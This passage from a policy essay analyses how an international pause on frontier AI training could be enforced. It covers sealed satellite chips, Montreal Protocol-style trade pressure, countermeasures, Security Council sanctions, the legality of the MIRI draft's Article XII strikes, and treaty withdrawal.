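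A second rule would allow large clusters if inspectors sealed the chips before launch and confirmed that they could only run approved models. The seals would be safer in orbit, where the owner can't open the satellite to break them, than on land, where an owner has years to tamper with the hardware. But inspectors couldn't fix a flaw discovered after launch, and an operator might exploit it with a software update. Radiation could also cause false alarms, because the monitoring system would have to distinguish memory errors from tampering. Forethought estimates 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable memory errors per chip each year, or roughly one to eight a year on a satellite with 77 chips.

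The seals should also make the chips stop unless they receive a new authorization code every few days. The United States and China could each hold part of the code, so that the chips would shut down if either country withdrew its consent. A government that left the pause then couldn't simply keep using its satellites. This scheme depends on tamper-resistant hardware that isn't ready, and nobody has shown that the locks would survive a determined attack by a government.

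The third rule would allow only satellites on the register of a state that had joined the pause. It would be the easiest to adopt and would make a government responsible for each satellite, but it wouldn't reveal what the chips are doing. It also wouldn't stop a party from defecting or bind a non-party that has its own rockets.

The pause should start with the ban on data centers in orbit but exempt small experiments such as Google's prototype. Linked satellites should count as one when judging whether an experiment is small. Governments could later permit sealed clusters registered to countries in the treaty, once independent teams had tried and failed to break the seals in tests on the ground. Even then, the treaty should limit how many chips each country may have in orbit, in case one of them finds a way around the seals.

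## When the responsible state will not act

The only government entitled to shut down a company's project may not have joined the pause, may be too weak to act, or may side with the company. Other governments can put pressure on that government, but they have few lawful ways to shut the project down themselves.

Under Articles 34 and 35 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it unless that state expressly accepts them in writing. If the United States and China agreed by treaty to ban all training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a country that hadn't signed could therefore still lawfully host such a run. A rule can also bind non-parties as customary law, but only once states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it.

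Parties can push other states to join, within limits. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty obtained by an unlawful threat or use of force, but it does not mention economic pressure.

### Trade terms that reward joining

The best precedent for economic pressure is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, sets out the protocol's trade rules. Parties had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also had to refuse non-parties' refrigerators and other listed products that contained the chemicals. A non-party could be exempted from these bans if the parties found that it fully complied with the protocol's limits and had supplied data to prove it.

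South Korea shows how the pressure worked. Its factories made 52 percent of the CFCs and similar chemicals it used in 1990, up from 36 percent a year earlier, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol were threatening to restrict goods made with CFCs, even those that contained none. South Korea joined in 1992. The following year the parties dropped the idea of restricting such goods, because detecting traces of the chemicals was either impossible or too expensive.

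Trade limits weren't enough to persuade India and China, which wanted money to pay for the change. The parties created a fund with $160 million for its first three years and added $80 million to cover those two countries. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, reviewed the results in 1997 and concluded that each new member shrank the market outside the protocol, which gave the next country a stronger reason to join. It found very few cases of factories moving to escape the rules, though smugglers were trading an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year. Every country had joined by 2009, according to *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023).

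A pause could copy the exemption for non-parties that comply. A country that refused to sign for political reasons could still buy chips if it let inspectors monitor them. This would also help with trade law, since de Anzizu warns that limits on non-parties may look like protectionism unless they mirror the limits among parties. Poorer countries would want something in return, as India and China did, such as money or computing services.

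The method would work best on countries that mainly want to use AI, and less well on a government that wants to build the most powerful system. CFCs had substitutes, some of them cheaper, and no country gained a military advantage by continuing to use them. But if nearly everyone else stopped training large models, the one country that continued could expect a growing lead.

### Countermeasures

A state can always respond to unfriendly behavior with lawful measures of its own, such as refusing visas or ending aid. A countermeasure goes further, because it would normally be illegal. For example, a government might suspend landing rights that it had promised another country's airlines. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles allow this on several conditions:

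- The other state must have broken a legal duty owed to the state that responds.
- The purpose must be to make it comply, and not to punish it.
- The response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible.
- The responding state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.
- It may not use force, and it must stop once the other state complies.

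The first condition rules out countermeasures against most non-parties, because a state that never agreed to stop AI training does not break a promise by hosting it. A party that tried hard to find a secret group and failed may not have broken its duty either. The case for countermeasures is strongest against a party that protects a company. Every other party could then claim to be injured, because under Article 42 a breach injures them all if it radically changes their position.

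Some digital measures might qualify. A government could suspend the authorization codes that let another party's chips run, then restore them later. Using software to physically wreck the chips would be irreversible and may count as force.

Proof that one country had cheated could also give the others a legal reason to resume training. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, any party may suspend a pause treaty for itself if another party's serious breach radically changes every party's position. The treaty should therefore require a waiting period, with inspections and sanctions, before any party uses this right.

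### The Security Council and the veto

The UN Security Council can bind states that never joined the pause, because they agreed to carry out its decisions when they joined the UN. Resolution 1540 relies on the same obligation. The Council must first find a threat to peace, and can then order sanctions or authorize force. Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test even though it had announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

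The Council has also dealt with a state too weak to act. In 2008 Somalia's transitional government couldn't stop pirates operating from its coast. With that government's consent, the Council let foreign navies enter Somali waters to fight the pirates. A country with a hidden cluster and few competent police might accept similar help, and its consent alone could make a joint raid lawful.

The usual obstacle to action by the UN Security Council is the veto held by its five permanent members: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. Even if the United States and China agreed to act, Russia could use its veto to protect its own companies or a friendly state that hosts the research. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea.

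Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the return of UN sanctions. Resolution 2231 lifted the sanctions but let any of several governments report a serious breach. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto a resolution to do so. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. Russia and China refused to recognize the result.

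The Security Council could adopt a similar resolution when a pause begins, with automatic sanctions on any state that shelters a forbidden project. The five permanent members would be more likely to accept this before they knew which state would be the target, though each would probably try to exempt itself.

| Tool | State that never joined | Party too weak to act | Party protecting a company |
|---|---|---|---|
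| Trade limits | Lawful, and strongest if it needs chips or markets | Of little use, since it lacks means and not will | Lawful if the treaty provides for them |
| Countermeasures | Rarely lawful | Lawful only if it did not make reasonable efforts | Lawful |
| Security Council measures | Lawful, if no one vetoes them | Lawful, and easier with its consent | Lawful, if no one vetoes them |
| Force without the Council | Only in self-defense | With its consent, or in self-defense | Only in self-defense |

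### Article XII of the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft does not rely on the Council. Its Article XII would let any party take "Protective Actions", including military strikes, to stop the development of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues set out this sequence:

1. A party needs credible evidence that "a State or other actor" is working toward superintelligence in violation of the draft's main articles, or imminently intends to. The target may be a party or a non-party.
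2. Except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations, milder steps come first, such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.
3. The party may then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips, or destroy hardware and facilities. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, and it must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
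4. At the start, or as soon as security permits, it must publish a statement that gives its purpose, names the activities and assets it is targeting, and commits it to stop on stated conditions.
5. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the work has ended, when the other side has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips, or when it decides for itself that the threat has passed. It may not use the action to annex territory or change a regime.
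6. The other parties promise not to retaliate or to treat the action as aggression.
7. The Executive Council reviews the action afterward. If it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can call for sanctions on the party that acted.

The article's reach is very wide, because it calls superintelligence a threat to all parties if someone develops it "anywhere on earth". But its trigger is flawed, because it requires a violation of the treaty's other articles, and a non-party cannot violate a treaty that does not bind it. The drafters presumably meant activity that the treaty would forbid to a party, and they should use that wording instead.

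The review is also weak because the consensus rule would let the United States or China, but not a smaller party, block a finding against its own strike.

The emergency exception could nullify the rule that sanctions come first. Article XI gives an accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, while a large cluster can cross the training limit in little more than a day. A government could therefore call almost any violation time-sensitive. But DeepSeek-V3 exceeded that limit without causing a catastrophe. A run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster months, which leaves time for sanctions and diplomacy. If a treaty allows force at all, the threshold for using it should be well above the ordinary training limit.

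### Whether Article XII is lawful

Without the Security Council's authorization, Article XII has to rely on self-defense. It cites Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognizes that right "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ limited armed attacks to the gravest uses of force, and a company that trains a model is not using force.

The right of self-defense depends on an attack, not only on the size of a danger. Few lawyers would say that neighboring states may bomb a careless virus laboratory, even though it could endanger the world. Advocates can reply that superintelligence might kill everyone and that nobody could respond once it existed. That is a serious moral argument for stopping the project, but it does not establish an attack.

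Many states accept that a country may defend itself before it is attacked. The usual test comes from the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that the need for self-defense had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". The American and British governments have since argued for a looser test, which would allow force at what may be the last opportunity to prevent an attack. Even that test presupposes that someone is planning an attack. The AI developers a pause is meant to stop would mostly be trying to build a useful product, and the feared disaster would be an accident.

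Under a related doctrine, the United States claims that it may strike attackers who operate from another state's territory if that state is unwilling or unable to stop them. It used this argument to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria in 2014. Other governments, including Brazil and Mexico, have criticized the doctrine, and the ICJ has never endorsed it. It wouldn't help much in enforcing a pause, because it only addresses where a state may defend itself and still requires an armed attack by the group.

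Necessity, a separate legal defense, can excuse an otherwise illegal act that is the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger, even when there is no attacker. When the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, Britain bombed the abandoned wreck to burn off its oil, and no government protested. A navy might make a similar argument for disabling an uncrewed ship full of chips on the high seas. But necessity cannot excuse aggression against another state, so it would not cover an air strike on a data center in a foreign city.

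Finally, the parties cannot consent for a non-party. When they promise not to treat a strike as aggression, they give up only their own right to complain. A party might be able to consent to force against itself. For example, the African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, though lawyers disagree about whether it can do so without the Security Council's authorization.

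Article XII could even void the whole pause treaty. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. Most lawyers count the ban on aggression as one. Article 44 does not allow a court to remove only the conflicting clause, so the limits on training would be void too. A court would probably avoid this by reading Article XII as permitting only what the Charter already permits. The drafters could remove the risk by writing that limit into the article, but it would then authorize very few strikes.

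### The strikes on Iran

Scher and colleagues cite the attacks on Iran's nuclear program as a precedent. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. In a letter to the Security Council five days later, the United States described the strikes mainly as collective self-defense of Israel.

The legal case for attacking Iran was stronger than it would be for attacking an AI laboratory in a state that had not joined the pause agreement. Iran belonged to the NPT, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found it in breach of its inspection duties the day before Israel attacked. Iran had also fired missiles at Israel in 2024. But American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had not decided to build a nuclear weapon and was at least a year from being able to put one on a missile.

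At the Council's emergency meeting on 22 June, only Israel clearly supported the American strike. Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone questioned or rejected its legality. Some Western governments were more sympathetic to Israel. France and Germany reaffirmed its right to self-defense, according to the law website Just Security, but that was not a clear legal defense of bombing nuclear sites.

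Scholars were more critical. According to Just Security, Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, argued that Israel could lawfully use force only if an attack had begun or was imminent. In a petition published by Völkerrechtsblog, international lawyers denied that "preventive self-defense" had any legal basis. ANU Reporter's *Why the US strikes on Iran are illegal* warned that other states could use the same reasoning whenever they liked.

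State practice has moved somewhat since 1981, when the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor. But China's position in 2025 matters most for a pause, because China would have to sign Article XII and help run the agreement. To do so, it would have to accept a much broader theory of self-defense than the one it rejected that year.

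The strikes also disrupted monitoring. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) reported that inspectors lost access to the sites and that the IAEA could no longer account for about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. An attack on a data center could similarly cause inspectors to lose track of model weights, which are much easier to move than uranium.

### Deterrence or war

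Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty could leave the threat of force unstated, as similar agreements often do. They prefer to state it because they think the pause depends on deterrence. A government that saw superintelligence as a prize might ignore sanctions but still fear losing its data centers. If it knew in advance what would trigger a strike, it would be less likely to provoke one by mistake. They also argue that written limits are better than none, because states will act anyway in an emergency. The United States and Israel, for example, reportedly built the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges, though no treaty authorized it.

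The promise not to retaliate could also prevent a limited strike from escalating. If China had already promised not to defend a non-party's illegal training run, an American strike on it would be less likely to start a war between the two countries.

The main weakness of this argument is that the threat is credible mostly against weak states. Neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centers without risking nuclear war, and attacking any other nuclear-armed state would carry the same risk to varying degrees. A country that feared Article XII would therefore have a reason to seek nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector. It could also bury its data centers or place them near hospitals.

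A strike may also strengthen a government's resolve. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's nuclear effort became a larger, secret weapons program after the Osirak bombing. Mistakes are likely too, because a data center running existing models can look much like one training a new model. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. Article XII would let a single government judge its own evidence.

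The danger of misuse seems greater than the extra deterrence. Powerful states can already threaten force, and governments considering a forbidden project know it. A treaty could get most of the benefit by committing its parties to automatic sanctions, chip seizures within their own territory, and coordinated but reversible digital measures. The parties could also promise not to retaliate for those steps, while the UN Charter would govern any use of force. The treaty should keep the draft's public statement requirement and its ban on annexation as limits on any party that uses force anyway.

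### When a party leaves

A government that wants to free its companies from the pause might withdraw from the agreement. Article XV of the MIRI draft allows this if extraordinary events have jeopardized the country's supreme interests. The state must give 12 months' notice, and in that time it must either move all covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the Executive Council approves or make them permanently unusable. Protective Actions remain possible after it leaves.

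*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) recommends a much shorter notice period of four months. In its scenario, a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the members and starts building a data center. Companies have completed a frontier data center in about four months, so a member that had to give four months' notice could still leave in time to stay ahead. A short notice period helps the member that is leaving, but it gives the remaining members less time to respond.

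Finke would include the clause only because he assumes that a serious rival might remain outside. He also proposes that the agreement last five years while a new organization works out the conditions under which governments could safely raise the limit. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A fixed end date creates another problem, because companies that expect the limits to lapse could hire staff, collect data and build power supplies for larger projects without starting a forbidden run.

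National law could still bind a company after its government left the treaty. If the United States withdrew, its statute against forbidden training would remain in force until Congress repealed it, unless Congress had tied it to the treaty. A president who opposed the pause could still tell prosecutors to ignore violations. Parties should agree to write statutes that outlast withdrawal, which would at least require a legislature to vote publicly before companies could lawfully resume the training.

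A company whose country had left the agreement would also face much the same pressure as a laboratory that had moved abroad. Parties would deny it chips, and their laws would still bind its subsidiaries in their territory and any of their citizens on its staff.

Earlier treaties have a discouraging record. In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of the required three months remained. Finke notes that many states still do not recognize the withdrawal. North Korea nonetheless tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A pause treaty should state that if a country suspends its notice of withdrawal and later renews it, the full notice period starts again.

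One country's withdrawal can also lead to another's. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, and the next day Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. If the United States or China left a pause, the other would have little reason to keep enforcing it against its own companies.

The requirement to give up chips is meant to prevent that, but a government leaving to resume training would be unlikely to obey it. One million H100s would be worth about $31 billion at the 2025 price, and their owners would resist giving them up. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger safeguards that the parties could build in before anyone wants to leave. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's clusters, or new chips could need regular approval from several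 governments, like the codes proposed for satellites. Both methods depend on the same unfinished hardware. The parties could instead place important data centers in third countries, which could seize them if the owner's government withdrew. That needs no new technology, but neither leading power would readily let another government control computers that its economy and army rely on.
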